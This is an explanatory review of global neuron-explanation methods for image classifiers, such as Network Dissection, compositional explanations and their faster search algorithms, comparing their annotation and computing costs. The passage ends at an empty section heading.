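# Global explanation methods for deep networks: what they cost in computing and in annotated data

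## What global explanation methods produce and how their costs are counted

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple numerical operations whose settings are learned from examples. Nobody decides in advance what each internal part will respond to, and there are many parts. *Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) counts about 8,000 in ResNet-34, a fairly small image classifier. A global explanation method describes what a trained network or its parts have learned over a whole dataset, usually by attaching a human concept to each part, which produces a long list with entries like "neuron 296: box". Researchers use such lists, among other things, to look for parts that have picked up something undesirable from the training data.

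Producing the lists takes computing time. Most of them also require human labour, because somebody has to mark which images contain a box before a program can find that a neuron responds to boxes. A method that depends on such marks cannot report a concept that nobody marked.

A local explanation concerns one output for one input. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) gives both local and global explanations of ResNet18, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs sorted by category. For a single photograph of a carton, the local technique Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the regions that contributed to the answer "carton", including a watermark. The global explanation covers thousands of images. It shows that neuron 296 responds to boxes and neuron 154 to Chinese text, and that both have strong connections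 to the "carton" output. The label on neuron 154 suggests that watermarks contribute to the answer "carton" in general, but it does not explain the answer for any particular photograph.

### The procedure most methods share

A unit is the part of the network under study, either one neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every location of an image, so each channel produces a grid of values, called an activation map, with one value per location. Many methods reduce this map to a single number per image by taking its average or maximum. A concept is a property that a human can name and that an input has or lacks, such as "dog" or "striped"; Bykov and colleagues define it formally as a function that returns 1 or 0 for every input. The probing dataset is the set of inputs that a researcher runs through the network to explain it,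 which may differ from the training data.

With these in hand, the researcher passes the probing images through the network, records every unit's activations, scores every unit against every concept, and reports the best match. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, write this as a comparison of two vectors. The vector $a_k$ holds the activation of unit $k$ on each probing image, and $c_t$ holds, for the same images, whether concept $t$ is present. Given a list $C$ of candidate concepts and some similarity score $s$, the label of unit $k$ is

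$$t_k=\arg\max_{t\in C}\; s(a_k,c_t).$$

Methods differ mostly in the choice of $s$ and in where $c_t$ comes from. One common score is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. It needs segmentation masks, annotations that mark pixel by pixel where a concept appears. The program turns the activation map into a yes/no map by keeping only values above a high percentile for that unit, enlarges it to the size of the mask, and compares the two over the whole dataset:

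$$\mathrm{IoU}(k,t)=\frac{\sum_{x}|M_t(x)\cap G_k(x)|}{\sum_{x}|M_t(x)\cup G_k(x)|},$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the mask of concept $t$ in image $x$ and $G_k(x)$ is the unit's enlarged yes/no map. A perfect match scores 1.

Another score, AUC, is the probability that a unit responds more strongly to a random input with the concept than to a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance. Computing AUC requires one activation value and one yes-or-no label from an annotator per image, which is why Bykov and colleagues based their method, INVERT, on it.

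The formula returns a label for every unit, even one that matches nothing on the list. Bykov and colleagues point out that the winning IoU score is often a small positive number, so the label may be due to chance. A label is therefore of little use without its score, and even a good score is relative to the concepts and images used.

### What the annotation costs

Recording $a_k$ takes one pass through the network, but collecting the concept labels in $c_t$ is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three paid raters label every image for a single pair of unit and explanation would cost them about $600.

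Masks are the dearest kind of annotation. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, describe a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs in which crowd workers outlined 2.5 million objects. Outlining took over 22 hours per 1,000 objects, or about 79 seconds each, which comes to some 55,000 hours for the lot. Only one worker drew each outline, about one applicant in three passed the training task, and three to five further workers judged every result. Finding out which categories each image contained took another 20,000 hours, and marking the position of every object about 10,000. (Lin and colleagues give the total as "over 70,000" hours; the stages add up to nearer 85,000.)

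That figure is for labelling separate objects and leaving the background blank. Labelling nearly every pixel takes far longer. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports more than an hour and a half per street photograph, including quality control, for 5,000 photographs. A later driving dataset, *MUSES* (2024), took 11,827 hours for 2,500 images, an average of 4.7 hours each.

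Cordts and colleagues also had 20,000 images annotated with rough polygons, which took under seven minutes per image. The polygons cover 67.5% of the pixels, compared with 97.1% for the fine annotations, mostly because they leave out object edges. When the team also annotated its 5,000 fine images in the rough style, 97% of the roughly labelled pixels had the same class as in the fine version. Rough polygons may be enough for explaining a unit whose activation map is a 7 by 7 grid, since exact edges probably add little.

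Expensive masks also contain errors. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), a single expert outlined everything in 25,000 images, adding new names as new things turned up, and ended with 3,169 names. When the same expert annotated 61 of the images again six months later, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The disagreements split almost evenly between boundaries, missed objects and naming (a big car was a "car" one time and a "truck" the other). Cityscapes, with a fixed list of 30 classes, reached 96% agreement between different annotators. The two tests are not quite alike, but consistent masks do seem harder to get with a long, open list of concepts, which is the kind of list needed for explaining units.

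A bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle around an object, takes less time to annotate than a mask. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a pipeline for the ImageNet boxes in which one worker draws a box, another checks it and a third looks for objects without one. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) puts the median time for this process at 42 seconds per box, against 7.4 seconds for its own boxes, which trained annotators drew with a faster clicking technique and nobody checked individually. Boxes matter here mainly as substitutes for masks. Bykov and colleagues filled in ImageNet boxes to run a mask-based method on ImageNet classifiers, where outlines were lacking. Filled boxes are crude masks. Lin and colleagues, for example, show a person posed so that most of the pixels inside the box are not part of the person.

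An image-level label records that a concept is present in an image, but not where. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, showed crowd workers a batch of candidate images with a definition and asked which ones fitted. At least ten people voted on a first sample of each category, and the team used their disagreements to work out how many votes the remaining images needed, which was about five for "Burmese cat" and far fewer for "cat". Checks on a sample of categories found 99.7% of the labels correct. In a talk on the project, Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, planned on two images a second and three votes per image, or 1.5 seconds of labour per label. At that rate, one person would need 19 years to label the 400 million candidate images then under consideration. The planned speed looks optimistic, since *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*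 (2026) reports 1.29 to 3.47 seconds for reviewing one class in one image, and 6.29 to 11.59 seconds for drawing or reviewing a box.

ImageNet labels took little labour partly because workers answered only one question about each image. A photograph labelled "dog" may also show a chair, and a method that treats a missing label as absence will use that photograph as a negative example of "chair". Labelling every concept in every image takes much more work. COCO's first stage did this for 91 categories with eight workers per image. It took 20,000 hours, or 220 seconds per image, even though workers could dismiss whole groups at once ("no animals"). *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) calculates from the same COCO figures that category labels alone take 28.8 seconds per object, while the whole process of producing a mask takes 122.4 seconds. On the same images and categories, complete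 labels therefore take about three quarters less labour than masks. The saving in computing can be several thousand times larger, as the arithmetic below shows.

Some methods need only a small set of example images for each concept. The user collects pictures that share, say, stripes, and the method tests the network against that set. Kondapaneni and colleagues rightly count this as annotation too, but the amount is small. At the 2026 review speeds, checking 100 pictures takes two to six minutes, not counting the time to find them.

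The last group of methods needs no concept labels from the user. Many of them take $c_t$ from an image-text model such as CLIP, which is trained to place matching images and texts close together in one space. Those methods still rely on human work, since people wrote the texts that CLIP learned from, but the user does not have to organise it.

These hours of annotation only have to be spent once, because anyone can download COCO. Researchers can reuse its masks if their network handles everyday photographs and their questions concern COCO's categories. If they have another kind of data, or a concept that no dataset lists, they need new masks, which take the full annotation time.

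### What the computing costs

The computing consists of forward passes, scoring, search, and building or running any helper model. A forward pass runs one image through the network. The number of forward passes depends on the size of the probing dataset, not on the length of the concept list. A program can store the activations, so it needs to run each image only once.

Scoring grows much faster. To a first approximation,

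$$\text{scoring cost}\;\propto\; U\times C\times N\times P,$$

with $U$ units, $C$ concepts, $N$ images and $P$ positions compared per image. Under image-level labels $P$ is 1. Under masks it is the number of pixels in the mask.

A mask of 112 by 112 pixels has 12,544 positions, so checking one unit against one concept on 60,000 probing images means processing 60,000 × 12,544 ≈ 753 million values. Image-level labels require only 60,000 values, one per image. Masks therefore require 12,544 times as many values as labels, however many units and concepts there are. For 2,048 units and 1,000 concepts, the totals are about $1.5\times10^{15}$ values with masks and $1.2\times10^{11}$ with labels.

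These are counts of values, so a program won't necessarily run exactly 12,544 times faster. A well-written mask program can skip images in which the concept never occurs, since the overlap there is zero and the union is just the unit's own active area. It can also store each mask position as a single bit instead of a byte, which reduces the masks for one concept from 753 megabytes to 94. Computing AUC directly from its definition would mean comparing 35.6 million pairs of images for a concept present in 600 of the 60,000 images. Sorting the images once by activation gives the same answer from their ranks, and the sorted order can be reused for every concept.

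Search adds computation when a label may combine several concepts. A compositional explanation is a label built with AND, OR and NOT, such as "dog OR llama". Trying every combination is impractical for long concept lists, so programs use beam search, which keeps only the few best partial answers at each step and extends those. The version that Bykov and colleagues describe first scores all $C$ concepts and their negations, or $2C$ candidates, and then scores $4BC$ new formulas for each concept it adds, where $B$ is the number of partial answers it keeps. With 1,000 concepts, $B=3$ and labels of up to three concepts, that is 26,000 scores per unit. Exhaustive search over the three-concept formulas would need about 32 billion, duplicates included. The 26,000 replaces $C$ in the product above, so the computation for a search over masks grows with both the number of formulas scored and the number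 of pixels.

Helper models account for the rest of the computation. Some methods use an image-text model or an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which draws masks automatically for any concept given as text. These helpers have to process every probing image, in addition to the network under study. Other methods train a helper first. MILAN, as Oikarinen and colleagues recount, trains a small network to describe the images that activate a unit most. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. These items, called features, then have to be explained in the same way as units. The computation a helper adds depends on how widely it can be reused. A model that somebody else has trained adds only its running time, while an autoencoder has to be trained for a specific layer of a specific network.

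Published run times mix all of this together. Bykov and colleagues, for instance, timed INVERT against an older mask-based method on 2,048 units from one layer of an object detector, using a single V100S graphics card and 7 by 7 activation maps for the older method. A newer card, a shorter concept list or larger masks would change the run time of the same method. Mask size alone can outweigh the other factors, since a comparison at 112 by 112 involves 256 times as many positions per image as one at 7 by 7. Run times are comparable only within one experiment, where every method uses the same hardware, concept list and mask size, and even there it matters whether the timing included the forward passes.

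## Network Dissection: naming units with human-drawn masks

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) names units with a program that compares each unit's activation maps with outlines of objects, parts and materials that annotators had already drawn on photographs. The same outlines work for any convolutional network that takes photographs, so naming another network's units requires only computing time. Another method is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask what those images have in common, but this requires more human work for every further unit.

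Network Dissection treats each unit as a tool, usually a very poor one, for outlining one kind of thing. If the places where a unit responds strongly match the outlines of dogs better than those of anything else on the list, the program labels the unit "dog".

### From activation map to label

After recording a unit's activation maps for all probing images, the program sets a threshold $T_k$ for unit $k$ such that

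$$P(a_k > T_k)=0.005,$$

where $a_k$ ranges over every value the unit produced, at all locations of all images. With 7 by 7 maps and 63,305 images, a unit produces about 3.1 million values, of which some 15,500 exceed the threshold. These need not be spread evenly. A unit that responds to trains may have most of its high values in a few hundred photographs.

Next, the program enlarges each activation map to the size of the masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours. Every position at or above $T_k$ counts as active. The program computes the IoU between the active area and each concept's masks, then labels the unit with the highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04. A unit gets only one label, even if several concepts exceed 0.04.

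Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels in the whole dataset, annotators marked 4,000 pixels as "lamp", and 300 pixels belong to both areas. The union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 300 = 4,700 pixels, and

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{300}{4{,}700}\approx 0.064.$$

The program accepts "lamp", although 70% of the unit's active pixels lie outside lamps and the unit misses 92.5% of the lamp area. With areas of this size, 193 shared pixels would have been enough for the program to accept the label.

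Chance alone would produce a much smaller overlap than that. If 1,000 pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, the dataset has 200,000 pixels and lamps cover 2% of them. A randomly active unit would share about 20 pixels with lamps, for an IoU of 0.004. But the program picks the best score from a long list of concepts, which gives a meaningless unit many chances to match something, especially among the rare concepts.

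Labels accepted in practice have scores similar to the one in the example. Bau and colleagues' project page shows 30 selected units from three networks, with labels such as "house", "dog" and "train" and IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293.

The 0.04 threshold is a convention. Bau and colleagues report that changing it alters how many units count as detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. The choice of threshold is therefore less of a concern when comparing networks than when judging whether a particular label is right.

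### Broden, the dataset behind the labels

The masks come from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. ADE, which a single expert outlined, supplies scenes, objects and parts. Pascal-Context adds objects, Pascal-Part adds parts, OpenSurfaces supplies materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplies textures. A program annotated the sixth category, colour, by assigning one of eleven common colour names to every pixel. Broden contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to conference slides from the group's laboratory, MIT CSAIL (2017).

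To merge the collections, Bau and colleagues combined synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and blocked 29 overly general words (such as "machine" for "car"). One pixel can have several labels in Broden, so a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden includes only concepts with at least 10 images. The average number of images per concept is 38 for scenes, 140 for textures, 491 for objects, 854 for parts and 59,250 for colours.

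Annotators of the original collections looked for different things, so a missing annotation does not always mean that the concept is absent. The program therefore computes the IoU for a concept only over images that have at least one annotation from the same category. This avoids false negatives, but the scores compared to choose a unit's label then come from different sets of images. For example, if street scenes have no texture annotations, a unit that responds to zigzag patterns can also respond to many things in street scenes without lowering its "zigzag" score.

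Scenes and textures have no outlines, so their annotations cover the full image. For these two categories, the method already uses image-level labels, applied to every pixel. This can give a low score to a unit that identifies a scene perfectly. For example, a unit active on one tenth of every bedroom photograph and nowhere else would have an IoU of only 0.10 for "bedroom."

The activation threshold causes a different problem for colours. A unit active on 0.5% of the pixels can score at most $0.005/c$ on a concept that covers a larger share $c$ of them, because the union is at least as large as the concept. This limit is approximate because enlarging the maps slightly changes the 0.5%. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels therefore cannot reach 0.04, however well the unit matches it. Each pixel has one of eleven colours, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels and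 can score at most 0.055. The most common colours probably cover too many pixels to reach 0.04.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the share of locations on which a unit counts as active, which was originally 0.5%. With a stricter threshold, they found fewer objects. With a looser one, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. For example, a unit that responded most strongly to paintings and another that responded most strongly to horses were both labelled "brown". The group chose 0.5% to bring out more specific concepts, which is sensible, but it means that the label describes only a unit's strongest responses.

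### The cost of running the program

Network Dissection requires only forward passes through the network, with no training or backpropagation (the backward pass that computes how each setting affects the output).

Comparing the units with the masks takes more computation. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a small image classifier from 2012, has 256 units. Pairing each unit with each of 1,197 concepts gives 306,432 pairs, each of which could involve every mask position in Broden.

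Skipping images that lack the concept reduces the counting by an amount that depends on the category. The average object appears in 491 images, under 1% of Broden, so skipping the rest reduces the counting more than a hundredfold. The reduction is almost nothing for colours, because the average colour appears in nearly every image.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) report in their code notes that dissecting that AlexNet layer takes about 40 minutes and requires 1.5 gigabytes for temporary files, plus a download of about 1 gigabyte for Broden. They do not name the hardware. A later version, CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, takes about 20 minutes for ResNet-18 and two hours for DenseNet-161, a much deeper classifier. Its results differ slightly from the first version's because it uses a faster method to enlarge the activation maps.

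These amounts are small compared with the tens of thousands of hours people spent drawing outlines for a collection such as COCO. Bau and colleagues needed no new outlines for Broden because they used existing collections, including ADE, which two of them, Zhou and Torralba, had worked on.

### What one set of masks made possible

Zhou, Bau and colleagues used the same masks to compare five types of classifier and a dozen networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving image puzzles or adding colour to grey photographs. Human raters could hardly have described the units again for every network. The group counted how many different concepts the units of a layer matched. ResNet-152 matched the most and AlexNet the fewest. Networks trained to recognise places matched more than those trained to recognise objects, perhaps because one place contains many objects. The networks trained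 without labels had many texture units but few object units, and the colouring network, which received only grey images as input, had almost no colour units.

(The count favours large networks to some extent, as Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge, because a layer with more units has more chances to match something.)

The most important use of the masks was to test whether naming single units makes sense. Earlier work had suggested that a random mixture of units is as easy to interpret as a single unit, in which case a list of unit labels would describe an arbitrary choice of directions. Bau and colleagues used a rotation to replace the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information because the next layer can undo it. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

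The extended paper confirmed that the rotation does not damage the network. After the later layers were retrained, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original. A network can therefore do its task about equally well whether its units match concepts or mostly do not, so the number of matched concepts is a limited measure of how good a network is.

The finding does not hold for every design. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the test on three ImageNet classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation again reduced the number of units that matched a concept. Rotation made no difference in a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, the step that sets negative values to zero separately in each unit. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this step,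 rotation increased the number. Before rotation, both of these networks had far fewer matching units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

Godfrey and colleagues attribute this to ReLU, which gives individual units a special status. The next layer can compensate if the units are reordered or rescaled by positive factors, but generally not if they are mixed before the ReLU. In a layer without ReLU, individual units lack this status. Network Dissection still labels each one, but other directions may be just as good or better.

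### The crowd evaluation

Bau and colleagues tested their labels with paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The network was an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and the test covered all five of its convolutional layers, from conv1 (nearest the image) to conv5.

The human descriptions came from an earlier study, in which three raters per unit looked at the image patches with the strongest responses and wrote a short phrase. New raters checked these phrases, and a unit counted as interpretable if its phrase passed. For those units, raters then saw 15 images with the strongest regions highlighted, along with either the human phrase or the program's label. They voted on whether the description fit most of the patches, without knowing which kind they had.

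| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages exclude units that people could not describe. At conv5, 71% of 194 units is about 138 good labels, or 54% of the layer. At conv1, about 21 of the 96 units have good labels. The comparison also somewhat favours the human phrases, because it included a unit only if an earlier group of raters had approved its phrase.

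Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result at conv1 to Broden, which has only enough colours and textures to describe a minority of the units there. Some of the disagreements between people and the program fit this explanation. For example, people described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", while the program labelled it "crosswalk".

Missing concepts probably don't account for the whole gap. In the extended paper's breakdown, raters approved 44% of the program's labels for colour units at conv1, against 92% of the human phrases, even though Broden names a colour for every pixel. The low ceiling on common colours may partly explain this, or people may have described finer shades than eleven names allow. At conv5, raters still approved only 39% of the program's labels for texture units, against 96% of the human phrases. The program's labels did much better there for objects (75% against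 90%), and for scenes they did slightly better than the human phrases (86% against 81%), though on only 21 units.

Object masks seem to have been worth drawing mainly for the last layer. They are much less useful for labelling the first layers, which would probably require a larger vocabulary of colours and textures than Broden's.

### What the masks rule out

A unit that responds to a concept that Broden does not label gets a low score or a wrong name. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is hard even to name. A unit can also score low because its concept is narrower than Broden's labels. For example, a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools covers a small part of all the chair pixels, so its IoU for "chair" is low and the program may not label it. The user cannot tell such a unit from one that responds to nothing specific by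 the score alone.

Network Dissection also gives each unit only one concept. *CoSy* (2024), a later paper on evaluating textual explanations, lists this restriction along with the need for masks. One unit in GoogLeNet responds to both horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Labels that combine several concepts can describe such units, but finding them takes a longer search. The method also cannot detect when several units together represent one concept, because it scores each unit alone.

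The method also requires each unit to have an activation map. The last three layers of AlexNet are fully connected, so each of their neurons takes input from the whole previous layer and produces one number per image. Network Dissection cannot label these neurons, although they are the closest to the network's answer, because a single number has no location to compare with an outline. Even when a unit has a map, the map may be off by a few pixels, because a unit does not always respond to the centre of the image region it covers.

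Network Dissection's most restrictive requirement is that someone must already have outlined the concepts in suitable images. Broden contains everyday photographs, so for a network that analyzes medical scans, a researcher would have to find or commission masks of the concepts its units might respond to, before knowing which concepts those are. One way to avoid this is to generate the masks with another model.

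Many of the masks also end up naming no unit. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of claims that networks learn human concepts, only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit. The masks for the rest are still somewhat informative, since they can show that no unit matches "ceiling", for example. But annotators had to outline every concept to find that out, and the network may still have learned a concept that matches no single unit, because the concept may be spread over several.

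Another objection in the same critique is that a match does not show what the unit does in the network. A unit may respond to lamps without affecting the answer "bedroom", and only an intervention such as removing the unit would show whether it does. Zhou, Bau and colleagues partly addressed this by training a simple classifier on the units' summed activations, in which each unit's contribution to an answer is its activation times a learned weight. For a photograph that the classifier called "gardening", the largest contributions came from units labelled "person", "arm", "plate" and "potted plant". These contributions show which units mattered to the added classifier, but the original network may use the units differently. In 2020, the group examined the causal role of units in an updated version of the method.

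### Slightly corrupted images, different labels

A unit's label depends on the probing images as well as the network, so small changes to the images can change the label. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) ran Network Dissection on VGG16, a classifier trained to recognise places, with the original Broden images and again with altered ones, and counted the units whose labels changed.

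The simplest alteration was Gaussian noise, a small random amount added to every pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changed the labels of about 6% of the units in the last convolutional layer. At 0.05 it changed about 18%, though the images still looked the same. The same noise changed fewer labels in earlier layers, with 6% in the last layer of the fourth block, under 1% in the last layer of the third, and none in the earlier layers tested. (The 28% in the paper's abstract is for MILAN, which writes descriptions with a trained network.)

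The type of noise matters as much as the amount. Bernoulli noise, which randomly moves every value up or down by a fixed step, changed 12.5% of the last layer's labels at a noise level of 0.02 and 42% at 0.05.

A changed label is not necessarily wrong. Srivastava and colleagues count any change, so a change from "house" to "building" would count as much as one from "bus" to "bed". Noise also alters what the network computes, so some units may really respond to other things in noisy images. Stable labels may also be poor. The first layers kept their labels best in this test on VGG16, but raters liked the first layer's labels least in AlexNet.

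Deliberate changes to the images do far more damage. Srivastava and colleagues wrote an algorithm that adjusts pixels to weaken a unit's response wherever its current concept appears and strengthen it wherever another concept appears. It altered fewer than 10% of the images and changed no pixel value by more than a set limit. With a limit of 4/255, too small to notice, it changed the labels of 96% of the tested units in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and nearly 99% in the last stage of a ResNet-50. Forcing a particular new label was harder, and worked for 57% of the VGG16 units and 32% of the ResNet-50 units at the larger limit of 6/255.

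In one case, the algorithm changed a VGG16 unit's label from "bus" to "bed" by altering 2,532 images, about 4% of Broden. The false label had an IoU of 0.17, well above the acceptance threshold and as high as many of the genuine scores on the project page, so a high score does not rule out tampering.

Srivastava and colleagues consider an auditor who checks a network for units that respond to skin colour, using probing images supplied by the network's developer. The developer could alter the images so that those units receive harmless labels. The auditor could easily detect this with Broden by downloading a clean copy and running the program again. The problem is more serious with specialised data, where the developer may own the only images with suitable masks.

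## Compositional explanations: the cost of searching combinations of masks

Network Dissection gives the label "bullring" to one unit in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found that this unit responds to many kinds of sports ground. Their description combines eight of them, including "tennis court" and "baseball field", and excludes football fields and railings. This ten-concept description has an IoU of 0.17, compared with 0.05 for "bullring" alone.

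Different units also often share the same single-concept label. In the same 512-unit layer of a network trained to recognise places, "pool table" was the best match for 15 units and "house" for 12. Only 42% of the labels used were assigned to just one unit. This rose to 97% when Mu and Andreas allowed up to three concepts per label.

### Building formulas from existing masks

A compositional explanation needs no new annotation, because the program builds its mask from existing concept masks. For "water OR river", it marks every pixel that belongs to either concept. For AND, it keeps only the pixels that belong to both, and for AND NOT, it removes the second concept's pixels from the first concept's mask. The mask for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" therefore contains the water and river pixels that are not blue. The program then scores the combined mask as Network Dissection scores the mask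 of a single concept.

With up to ten concepts per label, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged that 88 (69%) responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and the other 40 to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88, the words in the label have no obvious connection but the images do. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a unit that responds to vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. A formula can therefore indicate a concept missing from the annotations, though somebody has to look at the images to work out what it is.

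Some formulas helped to predict mistakes. One unit that contributes to the answer "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Other networks did not make this mistake, so the formula described a quirk of this particular network.

The rise in IoU is weaker evidence that longer labels are better, because a program that may use ten concepts has far more chances to find a good match than one that may use a single concept. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) compared single concepts with three-concept formulas on a ResNet-18. The mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of a unit's active area inside its label's mask rose only from 14% to 15%.

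### The number of possible formulas

With $C$ concepts, $m$ connectives and at most $n$ different concepts per formula, the number of formulas is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} m^{k-1}\,C(C-1)\cdots(C-k+1),$$

provided that each formula grows by one concept at a time. Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concepts. Three connectives (OR, AND and AND NOT) and a maximum length of three give about 12.1 billion formulas. (This is fewer than the 32 billion given earlier for 1,000 concepts, because that count included formulas that begin with NOT or contain OR NOT.)

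La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, estimate that exhaustive search in this setting takes $2.8\times10^{14}$ operations. They count two values per formula for every position in an image. With masks of 112 by 112 pixels, 12.1 billion formulas would come to about $3.0\times10^{14}$ values, close to their figure. But this count covers only one image, and the IoU sums the overlap over the whole dataset, so for a collection with tens of thousands of images the actual number is tens of thousands of times larger.

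La Rosa and Gilpin also estimate the running time, under the optimistic assumption that each formula takes 0.005 seconds. Broden's full list of 1,198 concepts allows 15.4 billion formulas, so a single unit would take about 21,000 hours, or 2.4 years. (They give 400 million hours, which does not seem to follow from their own assumption.)

### Beam search

Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. The program first scores each concept on its own, as Network Dissection does, and keeps the ten best. It joins each of these to every other concept with OR, AND and AND NOT, computes the IoU of each resulting pair, and keeps the best few. It then adds a third concept to those in the same way, and continues until the formulas reach the maximum length.

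La Rosa and colleagues keep ten single concepts and then five formulas at each later step. On Broden, this gives about 36,000 two-concept formulas and 18,000 three-concept formulas per unit, a total of about 54,000 instead of 15.4 billion.

Beam search is still slow, because for each formula the program has to combine masks over the entire dataset and compare the result with the unit's active area. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), La Rosa's thesis, identifies these repeated operations on dataset-sized matrices as the bottleneck. To run faster, the search has to rule out most formulas without processing their masks.

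### MMESH: ruling out formulas with boxes

La Rosa and colleagues use the Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic (MMESH) to calculate an upper limit on a formula's IoU. To get this limit, the program stores the area of each concept's mask in each image, the smallest box around the mask and the largest rectangle that fits inside it. It also counts how many of the mask's pixels are active for the unit under study.

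Suppose the dataset is a single image in which a unit is active on 100 pixels. "Dog" covers 300 pixels, 60 of them active, and "chair" covers 200 pixels, 30 of them active. For "dog OR chair", at most 60 + 30 = 90 active pixels can match. If the boxes around the dog and the chair share 50 pixels, the masks share at most 50 as well, so together they cover at least 450. The IoU can therefore be at most

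$$\frac{90}{100+450-90}\approx 0.20.$$

If the program has already found enough formulas with an IoU of 0.25, it can discard this one. Without the boxes, it would have to allow for the chair's mask lying entirely within the dog's. The limit would then be 90/310 ≈ 0.29, and the program would have to compute the exact score. The inner rectangles are useful for AND, where the program needs the smallest area that two masks can share.

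La Rosa and colleagues prove for all three connectives that the limit is never lower than the true IoU. The program therefore never throws away the formula that plain beam search would have returned, and MMESH changes only the running time.

In their test on 100 units of ResNet-18, plain beam search computed the exact IoU of 39,656 formulas per unit on average. A simpler limit based only on mask areas reduced this to 23,602. Adding the number of active pixels in each mask, but not the boxes, reduced it to 5,990. The full MMESH reduced it to 129, with a standard deviation of 712, so some units needed far more. The time per unit fell from over 60 minutes to under two on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

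### Replacing mask comparisons with counts

La Rosa and Gilpin found a different shortcut, which also makes it possible to search for the best formula overall. They divide the annotated pixels of a dataset into those with exactly one label and those with several. Many pixels in Broden have several. The IoU of any formula built with the three connectives is then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{I_1+I_2}{A+E_1+E_2},$$

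where $A$ is the number of pixels on which the unit is active. $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the formula's active pixels with one label and with several, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are its inactive pixels, divided in the same way.

This is the same IoU as before, but pixels with a single label are much easier to handle. Two concepts can never share such a pixel, so OR adds their counts, AND removes all of these pixels, and AND NOT leaves the first concept's pixels unchanged.

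For example, suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels. "Bed" covers 400 of them and 600 inactive pixels, while "sofa" covers 200 active and 300 inactive ones. If no pixel has more than one label, "bed OR sofa" covers exactly 600 active and 900 inactive pixels, for an IoU of 600/1,900 ≈ 0.32. The program calculates this by addition, without combining any masks. If all these pixels have several labels, the sofa pixels may also be bed pixels, and the IoU could be between 400/1,900 ≈ 0.21 and 600/1,600 ≈ 0.38.

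La Rosa and Gilpin use these limits in two programs. One is a beam search that works like the MMESH version but calculates its limits from the counts instead of from boxes. It returns the same formulas as plain beam search.

The other is the optimal search, which is not limited to a few partial formulas. For each concept, the program first calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that a formula beginning with that concept could reach, assuming the most and least favourable additions. It drops any starting concept whose upper limit is below another's lower limit. Next it takes the most promising candidate left and recalculates its limits image by image, which is slower but more precise. If the candidate still looks best, the program computes its exact IoU if it is complete, and otherwise extends it with every concept and connective. The search ends when no remaining candidate could beat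 the best formula found.

Like the MMESH limits, these upper limits are never too low, so the program cannot discard the best formula. The best formula is the one with the highest IoU among formulas of the permitted length and form, measured on one set of images and concepts, and it may still describe the unit incorrectly.

### How running time grows with the annotation

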